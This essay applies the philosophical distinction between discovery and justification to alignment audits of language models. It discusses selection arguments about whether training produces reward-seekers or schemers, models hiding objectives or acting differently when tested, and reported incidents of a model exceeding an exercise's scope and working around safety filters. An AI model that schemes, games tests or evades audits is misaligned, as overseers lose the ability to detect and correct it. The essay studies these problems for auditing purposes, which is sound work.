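# Context of discovery and context of justification in AI goal audits

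## Goal audits and arguments about what training selects

A goal audit is a systematic investigation of whether an AI model pursues objectives that its developers did not intend. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, carry out these audits before releasing a model, and usually call them alignment audits or alignment assessments. An auditor has to begin with some idea of which unintended goals to look for. Auditors often get this idea by reasoning about the model's training, since rewarding a kind of behaviour tends to produce goals that lead to it. The auditor then examines the model and reaches a verdict.

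Philosophers of science distinguish between the *context of discovery*, which covers how people come to consider a hypothesis, and the *context of justification*, which covers the reasons and evidence by which they judge it. The philosophers who drew this distinction had human scientists in mind, so applying it to goal audits extends their views.

### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

Developers train a language model rather than writing a goal into it. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and train it to predict text. They then adjust it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt, and the training algorithm changes the numbers to make whatever led to a high score more likely. Because the score depends on what the model did, two goals that would have led to the same action earn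 the same score, and training strengthens either one equally well.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, compare the situation to a company with a corporate spy on its staff. The spy does the job well while secretly working to gain power and influence. Performance reviews will not expose the spy, who has to perform well to pursue the secret agenda.

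Tests after training have a related problem, because a model may recognise them as tests. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent model, it had a second AI system review readings of the model's internal workings. In 43% of the audit transcripts, this reviewer linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model. The figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Good conduct in a test is to be expected both from a well-meaning model and from one that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

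Bad conduct is also ambiguous evidence of a model's goals. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a report on a cybersecurity exercise with Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs the model had gone beyond the intended scope of the exercise, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The list of actions did not establish why the model took them, and Anthropic separately investigated what they revealed about the model in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Less dramatic cases raise the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Mythos 5.1, a document published with the model's release, describes rare occasions on which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks. Anthropic judged that these actions served the user's task "rather than pursuing any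 independent goal", a conclusion about goals that goes beyond the record of what the model did.

### What it means for a model to have an objective

Words like "goal" and "want" come from human psychology, so it is fair to ask what they mean when applied to a network. Marks and colleagues give a behavioural definition, under which a model has an objective O if it behaves consistently with pursuing O across a wide variety of settings, including ones it did not encounter during training. The objective is hidden if the model also generally does not disclose it when asked.

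The definition is deliberately broad. A model may have several objectives at once, some of them in conflict, and they need not be the ones its developers were training for. The network also need not contain a representation of the objective, whether sentence-like or map-like. Marks and colleagues allow that such representations may exist, but a model without one could still have the objective if it behaved in the right way. So an auditor who searches a network and finds no trace of a goal has not shown that the goal is absent, and what the auditor does find inside matters as evidence of how the model would behave.

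A purely behavioural definition may be too generous, because any system can be credited with the aim of doing exactly what it does in exactly those circumstances. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes the goals of AI systems, accepts this consequence for its similar notion of a motivation and treats it as convenient, because the same vocabulary then covers both purposeful behaviour and habit. An auditor needs a stricter definition, and the one from Marks and colleagues is stricter because of its clause about settings outside training. Saying that a model aims to pass tests implies something, possibly false, about a kind of test it has never met, while saying that it aims to do whatever it did has no such implication. Saying that a model has an objective is therefore partly a prediction, and no finite set of observations covers every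 setting the prediction is about.

### What an auditor can examine

*Audit evidence* here means what auditors observe in the finished model, either in its behaviour or in its internal workings. *Black-box* methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, while *white-box* methods look inside it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of both. It takes alignment auditing to include the search for hidden behaviours of any kind, whether or not a goal lies behind them.

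The simplest black-box method is to talk with the model. An auditor can also write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which may draw out an answer it would otherwise avoid. Another method is to have the model write the *user's* next message or continue plain text outside any conversation, because a model that has learned to conceal something as an assistant may not conceal it outside that role. Automated auditors, which are themselves language models, can do this probing at a scale no human team could match.

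White-box methods work with *activations*, the numbers a network computes while processing a text. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into components that people can often label with a topic or an idea. In steering, auditors add a chosen pattern to the activations, such as one derived from the contrast between honest and dishonest answers, and check whether the model responds differently. Some auditors also use a separate network to describe activations in ordinary language.

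Auditors with enough access can also read the training data. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 includes a review of training data alongside an automated behavioural audit, white-box analysis and monitoring of the model's use inside the company. The training data review differs from the other methods because a suspicious document in the training set is a fact about how the model came to be, and the model may not have learned what the document would teach. On the definition above, the document is not audit evidence, even though auditors find it. Inferring the model's goal from it requires an argument about what training does.

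### Selection arguments

Suppose a company trains a model to write code. In each round of training, the model receives a programming problem, writes a program, and earns a reward for every automatic test the program passes. The developers want working programs, but a few of the tests contain mistakes, so a correct program fails them and a program tailored to them passes. A model motivated only to write working programs will then earn less reward than one motivated to pass tests. Since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever inside the network led to the rewarded actions, the motive to pass tests should gain influence over many rounds, possibly at the expense of the motive the developers intended.

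This is a *selection argument*, which uses facts about how developers trained a model to support a conclusion about its likely goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes the general method, using a coding model much like this one. One names a candidate goal, works out what a model with that goal would do during training, and asks how much those actions would cause training to strengthen the goal. A model that competently aims at a result will tend to bring it about, so it may often be enough to ask whether that result correlates with reward, without predicting any particular action. The essay also allows for factors other than reward, such as how simple a goal is for a network to encode.

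The argument favours three kinds of model. A *fitness-seeker* aims at reward, or at something else close to what causes training to reinforce its behaviour. A *schemer* performs well in training to gain power that it wants for some later goal, which may have nothing to do with code. A *kludge* has a mixture of narrower motivations, such as passing the tests it can see and pleasing whoever rates the result, that together produce highly rewarded behaviour.

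If these models were all capable enough, they would write much the same programs during training, but they could behave differently afterwards. If the developers openly offered a high reward for a plainly harmful act, a model that seeks reward would have a motive to accept, even if it knew that they would respond by trying to train the tendency away. A schemer would have a motive to decline so that it stayed undetected. A kludge's response would depend on which motivations went into it, and it might continue to behave as it did in training.

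### Which goals to test for, and what to conclude

An auditor of the coding model has to decide which hypotheses to test. The number of goals a model might have is unlimited, but time and computing power are not, and a test that suits one hypothesis may be useless for another. Offering the model a reward for misbehaviour is a sensible way to look for reward-seeking. A better way to look for scheming is to construct a situation in which the model has reason to think that nobody is watching. Philosophers call the decision to spend effort developing or testing a hypothesis *pursuit*, as distinct from believing it.

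After seeing the results, the auditor has to decide whether the hypothesis holds. This decision is the *verdict*, and it can easily be negative even when there was good reason to run the test. For example, auditors may test for scheming because it would be disastrous if present, and conclude that it is absent.

Few people would object to an auditor who looks for reward-seeking because the training seems to encourage it. Using the same argument to reach a verdict is more contentious. Suppose the model accepted the reward for misbehaviour in some runs and refused it in others, and the white-box readings can be interpreted in more than one way. One auditor proposes leaning towards reward-seeking, on the ground that everybody knows this kind of training favours it. A colleague replies that the argument would apply just as well to any other model from the same training process, and that the developers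 commissioned the audit to find out about this one. The colleague also doubts that the team's expectation of reward-seeking, which was its reason for running the test, should count again as a reason to read the results that way. The first auditor answers that it would be strange to throw away relevant information just when the other evidence is weak.

The colleague's position is *strict separation*, under which selection arguments may guide the search but must not count toward the verdict. The philosophers' distinction raises the question of whether an auditor should accept strict separation in goal audits, or could even comply with it.

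Current practice does not obviously follow the rule. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic asks whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 has dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across situations. One part of the answer, on prior expectations, includes a selection argument against such goals, namely that the training tasks were mostly too narrow to give the model much incentive to seek power. In other parts, Anthropic reports what the alignment assessment of the finished model found and argues that the model could not have hidden such goals from the assessment. Anthropic holds that no single part would be enough, but that together they make the chance of such goals very low.

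Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers later models, likewise uses both sorts of reason to support a single rating. It considers it "somewhat unlikely" that the training processes produced pervasive undetected misalignment, and "unlikely", given the alignment assessment, that a severe form is present. Two further arguments, one from experience with earlier models and one from deliberate attempts to train bad ones, bring the overall rating to "very unlikely". A defender of strict separation can accept this, because a risk report exists to inform a decision about deployment. They could hold that such a decision should consider everything relevant while the audit's own verdict should rest on audit evidence alone, though somebody would then have to say where the audit ends.

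### Bayes' rule in odds form

Part of the disagreement is easier to state with a rule from probability theory. The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the odds:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are the odds before one counts the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, the rule reads

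P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

Suppose a car will not start and its owner suspects a flat battery. She turns the key and hears rapid clicking. If a flat battery produces this sound eight times in ten and other faults produce it two times in ten, the likelihood ratio is 4. If she began with even odds on a flat battery, the odds are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If she began with odds of 9 to 1 because she remembered leaving the headlights on overnight, the same clicking raises them to 36 to 1, or about 97%. If a garage fitted a new battery last week, she might begin at 1 to 8, and the clicking raises the odds to 1 to 2, so the battery is probably still fine.

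The rule also helps explain why good behaviour in training reveals so little about a model's goals. It can compare two hypotheses directly if the rival hypothesis takes the place of "not H". If a schemer and a fitness-seeker were equally likely to behave well in training, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and observing good behaviour leaves the odds unchanged. Good behaviour does lower the odds on any goal that would have made the model perform badly, but it can't distinguish among the remaining goals.

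*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares its method to Bayesian updating, where the pressure of reward plays the part of the evidence and the result is a forecast of which goals training will produce. This could be confusing, because an auditor examines the finished model, and the forecast comes before any of the audit evidence. If the forecast bears on how probable a goal is, it belongs in the prior odds, with the headlights and the new battery, while a response to a test or a pattern of activations enters through the likelihood ratio, as the clicking does. Strict separation would have the auditor work like a mechanic who reports how strongly the clicking points to the battery but does not let the story about the headlights affect the diagnosis.

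## Strict separation in Reichenbach and Popper

Strict separation takes its vocabulary from the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach and much of its force from his Austrian contemporary Karl Popper. Both men distinguished how someone arrives at a theory from whether the theory holds up, but they disagreed about whether a theory can have any support before scientists test it. Their disagreement matters to an auditor because a selection argument offers support for a theory before it is tested.

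### The dispute in Prague

In *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, Nyrup (2017) says the distinction probably dates from a conference in Prague from 31 August to 2 September 1934. The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted philosophy to be as rigorous as logic and the empirical sciences, met there with its associates. Reichenbach opened a debate on induction, which is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, and argued that probability theory could solve the old problem of justifying it. Popper, Rudolf Carnap and Otto Neurath challenged him.

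Neurath objected that two theories can fit the observations equally well, and that no systematic rule then determines which one scientists should choose. They have to decide by convention, and their values influence the decision. Reichenbach replied in a short 1935 note, "On the Induction Machine". He argued that the choice can't be a mere convention because people use theories to predict the future, and that the observations do show some theories to be more reliable than others.

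To support this reply, he divided scientific work into two processes. Finding a theory, like guessing riddles, is "hardly rationalisable". Presenting it in public follows the rules of induction, even if no scientist ever applies them with complete rigour. In principle, an engineer could build a machine to apply them.

In his remark about riddles, Reichenbach conceded that discovery does not follow rules. He could do so because he needed to show only that justification does. As Nyrup observes, his main point would still hold if discovery turned out to be more rational than guessing riddles. The 1935 note is therefore weak support for dismissing the reasons that lead people to a hypothesis.

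### Rational reconstruction and the four tasks

Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, gave the two contexts their English names. He used the distinction to contrast a scientist's actual thinking, which is vague and skips steps, with a *rational reconstruction* of it, a term he took from Carnap. The philosopher keeps the starting point and conclusion of the scientist's reasoning and inserts between them a chain of steps that could justify the conclusion. The chain must still correspond to what the scientist meant. Reichenbach compares the reconstruction to a mathematician's published proof, as opposed to the way the mathematician found the theorem. He adds that even the published proof only approximates a reconstruction, because authors abbreviate, tolerate small inaccuracies and leave traces of their motives.

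Reichenbach assigns one task to psychology and three to epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Suppose an auditor becomes convinced that a coding model aims to pass tests, after a colleague's remark at lunch and an evening reading transcripts. Psychology's task is to explain how the auditor came to believe this.

The *descriptive task* of epistemology is to write out the auditor's argument, which is that the model passed the faulty tests as well as the sound ones, that a model that only wanted working programs would have failed the faulty ones, and that this model therefore aims to pass tests. The *critical task* is to judge whether the argument is valid and reliable. A critic might object that a model that wanted working programs could have mistaken the faulty tests for part of the specification. The *advisory task* concerns decisions that are neither true nor false, such as which unit of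 length to use. Auditors make such a decision when they settle how consistently a model must pursue something before they call it an objective. A philosopher can recommend an answer or just set out what each answer would commit the auditors to.

Aufrecht (2018) emphasises in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* that the reconstruction has to preserve any logical errors in the original, so it does not repair the auditor's argument. Reichenbach allows that a reconstruction may contain steps nobody can justify. Aufrecht also argues that the two contexts separate only the task of psychology from the descriptive task of epistemology. Readers have usually placed all three of epistemology's tasks in the context of justification, but Aufrecht places the critical and advisory tasks outside the distinction.

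The textual evidence for Aufrecht's reading is good, since Reichenbach introduces the two terms while explaining the descriptive task and then does not use them again for about three hundred pages. But he also writes that the reconstruction already performs part of the critical task, so the boundary between the two tasks is less sharp than Aufrecht suggests. If Aufrecht is right, the context of justification contains the argument that a critic will judge, whether or not that argument is good.

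### Popper's questions of fact and of validity

Popper published his own version of the distinction in 1934, in the book later translated as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* quotes the central passage, which uses two legal terms from Immanuel Kant. Popper says that how a new idea occurs to somebody, whether a musical theme or a scientific theory, is a question of fact (*quid facti*) that may be of great interest to psychologists. The logic of knowledge deals only with questions of validity (*quid juris*), such as whether a statement can be justified or tested, and whether it depends on other statements or contradicts them. Popper held that conceiving a theory neither calls for logical analysis nor permits it. He thought philosophers should study the systematic testing that every idea must undergo before anyone takes it seriously.

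The two versions sound alike, and Aufrecht notes that Reichenbach and Popper were corresponding about these ideas at the time, but they had very different views of what a test does. Reichenbach thought that evidence makes a theory more probable, by induction. Popper rejected induction and held that scientists deduce predictions from a theory and try to show that they are false. In his view, a theory that survives has withstood some attempts to refute it without becoming probable.

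Popper supports strict separation better than Reichenbach does. In Popper's view, even passing a test does not make a theory probable, so an argument made before any test can hardly do so. But an auditor who followed Popper fully could report only whether the scheming hypothesis had survived its tests. The auditor could not report whether the model was probably a schemer, which a developer deciding whether to release the model would want to know.

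### The case for separation

Philosophers call judging a claim true or false merely by where it came from the *genetic fallacy*. A car owner may suspect a flat battery because her horoscope warned of a loss of energy and be right, while an experienced mechanic may suspect the battery for excellent reasons and be wrong. The reading on a voltmeter doesn't depend on why anyone suspected the battery. Aufrecht quotes the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who was happy for scientists to inspect entrails if that helped them get results, because he thought the philosopher's job begins with what they produce.

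According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most twentieth-century philosophers held that early modern writers considered knowledge secure if it was obtained by the right method. In this account, later writers judged a hypothesis by comparing its consequences with observation, and it became widely accepted that an idea's merit does not depend on how someone arrived at it. More recent historians have found the contrast less sharp, with both ways of thinking present in the eighteenth century.

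Schiemann (2003), in *Criticizing a Difference of Contexts*, gives a careful version of the principle, in which a claim's legitimacy does not depend on a report of its origin, but people may still refer to that origin when they ask whether the claim is valid. For example, a neighbour who says that the headlights were on all night is more believable if he was awake to see them. It is a fallacy to treat the origin as settling the question, but it is reasonable to consider it where it bears on the truth. The fallacy also does not distinguish the origin of the auditor's hypothesis from the origin of the model's goal, and a selection argument is about the goal.

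The need for agreement is a better argument for separation, at least in goal audits. One auditor may believe that reinforcement learning on difficult tasks tends to produce schemers, while another regards this as speculation. If both may use their theories of training to reach a verdict, they could agree about every line of the same transcripts and still disagree about the verdict. Their readers would then have to settle the dispute about training before they could use the audit.

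Suppose the auditors agree before testing that a schemer would be much more likely than a fitness-seeker to misbehave when it had reason to think nobody was watching. They can then agree on how far the results favour one hypothesis over the other, whatever they think about training. Likewise, the owner and the mechanic can agree about what the clicking indicates while arguing about whether she left the headlights on. Such agreement is valuable while theories of what training does to a model's goals remain so unsettled.

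By 1980 the distinction had many critics, whom Siegel (1980) sorts into two groups in *Justification, Discovery and the Naturalizing of Epistemology*. Some attacked the distinction directly. Others attacked the related division between psychology and epistemology and wanted to "naturalize" epistemology, roughly, to make the study of knowledge part of the empirical study of how people think. Siegel argues that both groups fail, and that we cannot properly understand how scientific claims purport to portray the natural world without the distinction.

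The example of the auditor's lunch helps show why one might side with Siegel. Even a complete psychological history of the auditor's conviction would not settle whether the model aims to pass tests. But one can accept this and still reject strict separation, because a selection argument might help to answer both questions even though they are distinct.

### What Reichenbach allowed before a test

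Reichenbach's work gives little support to the view that nothing from before the test should count. In 1936 the philosopher Ernest Nagel reviewed Reichenbach's book on probability and complained that it did not describe how physicists reason. Nagel wrote that physicists seldom discuss how probable a theory is, and that they accept theories partly on aesthetic grounds, partly because they know of no alternative, and partly because they have tested the consequences.

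According to Nyrup, Reichenbach replied in 1938 that only testing belongs to the context of justification. A sense of harmony may help somebody solve a problem in geometry, but the solution is correct because it follows from what the problem specifies. This sounds like strict separation, but in the same reply Reichenbach insisted that even before a test there must be "a net of inductive relations leading from the facts to the theory", because otherwise nobody could seriously maintain the theory.

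Reichenbach makes the same claim in *Experience and Prediction*. He writes that Einstein's theory of gravitation was a great discovery even before astronomers confirmed it, because Einstein saw that the known facts already pointed to it. A clairvoyant's forecast has no such connection with observation and can come true only by luck. For Reichenbach, the situation before confirmation differs from that afterwards "only in degree". The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon would later treat this kind of support as a prior probability.

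His discussion of Newton illustrates the inductive relations. Galileo had measured falling bodies and Kepler had studied observations of Mars, and each had found a mathematical law that fitted his data. Newton found a single formula that covered both laws. Each man's data then supported the other's law as well as his own, so both laws became more certain.

A selection argument starts from known facts and proceeds by steps that anyone can write down and criticise. On Reichenbach's 1938 view, a good selection argument would give the hypothesis some probability before the audit, and the tests would then raise or lower that probability. A bad one would fail under criticism, but neither would be rejected merely because it came before the tests.

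Reichenbach took a stricter position in his 1944 book *Philosophic Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, which discusses the analogies Erwin Schrödinger used as he helped develop quantum theory. According to Nyrup, Reichenbach granted that such analogies could make a hypothesis plausible and called them "an excellent guide within the context of discovery". But he concluded that only its empirical success supports quantum mechanics, and he declined to analyse Schrödinger's reasoning any further.

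Even here, Reichenbach objected specifically that the analogies relied on assumptions about a single particle that might not hold in general. He could not have questioned their strength in this way without first considering them as evidence. An auditor might object in the same way to a selection argument developed for a small model with one kind of reward and then applied to a large model with many kinds. This flaw might leave the argument with almost no weight, and calling the argument part of discovery would add nothing to the objection.

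Schiemann (2006), in *Inductive Justification and Discovery*, finds this wavering throughout Reichenbach's work. The earlier writings tend to treat discovery as something philosophers can rationalise and the later ones tend to exclude it, but the change is not strictly chronological. In 1935 Reichenbach compared discovery to guessing riddles, but he also criticised Popper's book because he thought the construction of hypotheses ought to be rationalised. Towards the end of *Experience and Prediction*, he writes that scientists' discoveries conform to the rules of induction to a surprising degree, whatever the scientists believe about instinct and the harmony of nature. A defender of strict separation can use Reichenbach's terms but will have to argue independently for excluding discovery.

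### The rule for auditors

For auditors, strict separation becomes a rule about what may go into two documents, the search plan and the final report.

The search plan can include almost anything. Auditors of the coding model might cite the selection argument for reward-seeking as their reason for planning to offer the model a reward for misbehaving. They might also cite a suspicious document from the training data, a problem with an earlier model, an estimate of how much harm a particular goal would do, or a hunch. Any of these can affect which hypotheses they test first and how many runs they devote to each.

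The final report has to be more selective. It can state the hypothesis, the tests, the number of runs, the results and the white-box readings, and it can estimate how much more probable those findings are on one hypothesis than on its rivals. That estimate requires some theory of how a schemer or a fitness-seeker would act. The rule permits such a theory, because without one no observation would be evidence for or against scheming. The report must leave out any claim about which of these models the training was likely to produce.

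The ban applies to reassuring claims as well as alarming ones. The auditors may not support a verdict of reward-seeking by saying that this kind of training usually leads to it, or a clean verdict by saying that the training tasks were too narrow to encourage a desire for power. They may explain why they chose a test, as long as the verdict doesn't depend on the explanation. One way to check is to delete every sentence about training from the report and see whether the verdict still follows.

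The rule is mainly meant to stop a team from using a favoured theory of training in place of missing evidence. Suppose a team believes, from the training alone, that the odds are 9 to 1 that a model seeks reward. It then runs tests, but the results are equally probable whether or not the model seeks reward. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1, and the team could still report a 90% probability that the model seeks reward.

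Bayes' rule allows this conclusion, but the team could have written it before running any tests. A developer who read "90%" in an audit report would assume the audit had found something. Under strict separation, the team has to report that its tests did not discriminate between the hypotheses, so the developer learns that better tests are needed.

A comforting theory can mislead readers just as much. If the team starts with odds of 1 to 20 that the model is a schemer, and the audit results are four times as probable if it is a schemer as if it is not, the odds rise to 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. A report that said only that the model was probably not a schemer would hide that the audit evidence pointed towards scheming. Under strict separation, the report would state the factor of 4.

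However, readers cannot work out the probability of scheming from that factor alone. An auditor who keeps to the rule can report the strength of the evidence, but readers must get the starting odds from somewhere else.

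## The case that reasons to test differ from reasons to believe

A defender of strict separation who finds too little support in Reichenbach might turn to the American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. In papers from 1958 to 1965, Hanson argued that reasons for suggesting a hypothesis differ in type from reasons for accepting it. If he was right, a selection argument could be an excellent reason to test a model for reward-seeking without being a reason to conclude that it seeks reward.

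### Hanson's two types of reason

Hanson thought that philosophers had neglected how scientists arrive at their theories. In *The Idea of a Logic of Discovery* (1965), he quotes Popper, Reichenbach and the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite to show that the "approved answer" is that discovery has no logic. He is a little unfair to Reichenbach, because he inserts his own terms in brackets and so makes Reichenbach seem to exclude all reasons for suggesting hypotheses from philosophy. Yet on the page Hanson cites, Reichenbach praises Einstein's reasoning from before astronomers tested his theory.

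In Nyrup's reconstruction from the papers, Hanson himself held that a scientist can have good reasons to propose a hypothesis before anyone has tested it. The hypothesis may resemble a theory that worked elsewhere, or it may be simple, symmetrical or elegant. Such reasons make it a "plausible conjecture", but they "could never by themselves establish" it. Hanson inferred that they must be "different in type" from the reasons scientists eventually have for accepting it.

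This inference is weak. Rapid clicking is a reason to believe that a car's battery is flat, even though it could never establish this by itself. A reason can fall short of proof just because it is not strong enough. According to Nyrup, Hanson also allowed that the same considerations can count in favour of a hypothesis after testing, and he thought they were worth using because they had been fairly reliable in past experience. If simple hypotheses of some kind have usually turned out to be true, the simplicity of the next one is a reason to believe it. So Hanson needed a better argument for a difference in type.

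### The retroduction schema

Hanson called the reasoning that leads to a new hypothesis *retroduction*. He took the idea from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who also called it abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the schema that Hanson published in 1960, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone encounters surprising phenomena.
2. The phenomena would not be surprising if a hypothesis of type H were true, because they would follow from it as a matter of course.
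3. Therefore there is good reason to elaborate a hypothesis of type H.

Hanson's conclusion is that a hypothesis is worth working on, whereas Peirce's version, as *Abduction and Inference to the Best Explanation* presents it, ends with a "reason to suspect that A is true". Suspecting something already involves believing it a little, so Hanson's wording better fits a strict separation between reasons to test and reasons to believe.

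Hanson's conclusion also concerns a type of hypothesis, and leaves open which hypothesis of that type is correct. A footnote in his 1965 paper shows how known results can narrow the search. Kepler had found that the square of a planet's orbital period T varies as the cube of its distance r from the sun. Christiaan Huygens had found that the force needed to keep a body moving in a circle varies as r/T². Ignoring constants and replacing T² with r³ gives a force that varies as r/r³, or 1/r². Someone seeking a law of gravitation should therefore look among laws in which the force weakens with the square of the distance. The calculation leaves much undecided, including whether the same force acts between any two bodies.

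Nyrup points out that in 1965 Hanson described retroduction and ordinary testing as having the same formal criterion of success, namely that the hypothesis entails the phenomena. The scientist's task differs, however. A tester starts with a hypothesis and works out what it predicts, while someone reasoning retroductively starts with a phenomenon and looks for a hypothesis that would explain it. This difference between the activities does not show that the resulting reasons differ in kind, because the same fit between hypothesis and phenomenon could support both a decision to test the hypothesis and some degree of belief in it.

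### Where a selection argument fits the schema

Suppose an auditor reads transcripts from the coding model and finds programs that print whatever answer a faulty test expects. That would be surprising if the model's only goal were to write working programs. It would be a matter of course if the model aimed at something like passing tests, so the auditor has good reason to develop hypotheses of that type. The type is fairly broad, since the goal might be to pass the tests, to get the reward that follows, or to have a rater think well of the work. The auditor would need further tests to tell these goals apart. Hanson's restriction to types suits goal audits well, because "fitness-seeker" names a family of goals.

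However, this auditor began with the finished model's behaviour, which is audit evidence. A selection argument may begin with the training setup instead, as the one about the coding model's faulty tests does. The auditor could make that argument before seeing any of the model's programs. It need not involve any surprise, because everyone may already have known that large test collections contain mistakes.

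The second step of the schema does not fit well either. A reward-seeking model would not explain why the tests were faulty, since the faults came first. Retroduction works from an effect back to a possible cause, whereas a selection argument works from a cause to a likely effect. Treating the model's high training scores as the phenomenon to explain would force the argument into the schema, but those scores should surprise nobody, because developers train a model until it scores highly. High scores would also be a matter of course if the model were a fitness-seeker, a schemer or a kludge, so the schema would give equal grounds for considering each of them.

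This poor fit matters for strict separation. Under the schema, the reason to consider a hypothesis is that it would explain something if it were true. In a selection argument, the reason is that something was present that tends to make the hypothesis true, as when the owner of the car remembers leaving the headlights on. It is harder to treat that as only a reason to look. Hanson's account of retroduction therefore does not show that selection arguments belong only in the search.

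### Schon's objection and Hanson's concession

In a 1959 comment on Hanson's first paper, Donald Schon objected, in Nyrup's account, that Hanson had conflated the reasons for suggesting a hypothesis with how somebody comes to formulate it. Hanson replied in 1960 that he had been unclear and wanted to give an account only of the reasons. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, quotes Hanson's clarification that he meant "such justification as there might be for suggesting H", even before any experiment. Hanson later dismissed Newton's thoughts while working out the law of gravitation as irrelevant. He also wrote that Kepler's faithful record of his own insights and blunders does not help with the questions of logic that interest philosophers.

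The concession made Hanson's position clearer but also much less ambitious. Aufrecht reports that the philosopher Thomas Nickles complains that Hanson didn't analyse how scientists generate ideas, although they have routines that make fruitful ideas more likely. Laudan (1980), in *Why was the Logic of Discovery Abandoned?*, is amused that Hanson championed a logic of discovery but ended up with a method for evaluating hypotheses. Matthew Lund, who edited the second edition of Hanson's *What I Do Not Believe, and Other Essays* (1971), blames the retreat partly on Hanson's confused assumption that psychological and logical analysis were entirely distinct. Elsewhere, Hanson allowed that different forms of analysis can apply to the same subject.

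An auditor can easily apply the distinction that Schon demanded. A colleague's remark at lunch may explain why the auditor thought of test-passing, while the mistakes in the tests justify putting it on the list. The explanation and the justification can also coincide. Nyrup reports that Robert McLaughlin argued in 1982 that scientists often use an analogy or a symmetry to construct a hypothesis, which then has an argument in its favour from the start. An auditor who studies the reward scheme and asks what goal it would strengthen is in the same position, because the reasoning that produces the hypothesis also supports it. It would be a mistake to discard that reasoning merely because it also explains how the auditor had the idea.

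### Too many hypotheses, and the case of Kepler

Other critics complained that the schema admits too many hypotheses. Several hypotheses will usually explain the same surprising phenomena, so explaining them can't be enough to make a hypothesis worth developing. The program that prints the expected answer would be unsurprising if the model wanted reward, but equally so if the model had taken the faulty test for part of the specification, had copied a habit from human programmers, or was a schemer protecting its record. With some ingenuity, one could extend this list indefinitely.

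An auditor with two weeks and a fixed computing budget has to rank the candidate hypotheses, and Hanson's schema gives no way to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also concludes that one needs additional criteria to evaluate what abduction yields. Hanson can reply that he promised only a good reason to elaborate a hypothesis, and that there may be good reasons to elaborate many. That reply would be fair if the auditor had the time and computing power to elaborate them all.

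Hanson's favourite historical example was Kepler's discovery of the elliptical orbit of Mars, which he attributed to retroduction, or reasoning back from puzzling observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that this is not an adequate account of what Kepler did. After the concession to Schon, Hanson could answer that he was describing good reasons and not Kepler's thoughts. But he had used such episodes to show that retroduction had led to important discoveries. Without them, he had less evidence that hypotheses selected by retroduction are worth testing.

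### Pursuit as a separate question

Most participants in this debate assumed that a reason to work on a hypothesis is a weak reason to accept it. Wesley Salmon, for instance, answered Hanson by treating Hanson's reasons as prior probabilities. In 1980 the American philosophers Larry Laudan and Martin Curd each challenged the assumption. According to Nyrup, Laudan thought earlier writers had confused the moment someone first has an idea with the question of whether to work on it. He assigned that question to a *context of pursuit* and denied that it belonged to justification. Curd also held that the important question before a test is whether a hypothesis deserves pursuit, which is different from how probable it is.

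Curd thought the standards for pursuit could also be used to judge how scientists generate hypotheses. Laudan believed that a method of generating hypotheses is justified only if it produces hypotheses that are likely to be true, and he doubted that any method did so reliably.

One motive for treating pursuit separately was a puzzle about new theories. A new theory has usually passed fewer tests than its established rival. If scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, nobody would do the work that might give the new one enough support to compete. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, calls this the problem of innovation and explains how pursuit helps solve it. A scientist can reasonably work on a theory because of what it might become, while still thinking its rival better supported.

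Nyrup gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that electrons can move only in certain stable orbits and give off radiation only when they jump between them. This contradicted the accepted theory of electrodynamics. His model yielded a formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen with the same form as one already established by experiment. Bohr did not say the model was true or even probable, and he told a colleague he felt he had to wait for experimental results. But he argued that other physicists should test it and develop its general approach. His articles gave good reasons to work on the model, though they would make little sense as a defence of its truth.

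The standards for defending a decision to test a hypothesis are usually lower than those for accepting it. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) observes that scientists choosing what to pursue regularly rely on analogies and rules of thumb that would look suspect as grounds for accepting a theory. Auditors can rely on them too when planning what to search for.

*Scientific Promise* concludes that discovery and justification can't be strictly separated, because promise both guides where scientists look and justifies their looking there. This is a good objection to the view that everything before a test is beyond rational criticism. It is a weaker objection to strict separation as a rule for auditors, because promise justifies only the decision to look.

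### The economy of research

Peirce had already suggested how to judge a decision to pursue a theory. He imagined someone asking why an investigator needs reasons at all, when people are free to examine whatever theories they like. He answered that it is "a question of economy", because an investigator who examined every foolish theory would never reach the true one, short of a miracle. Testing one theory takes time, energy and money that could have been used to test another.

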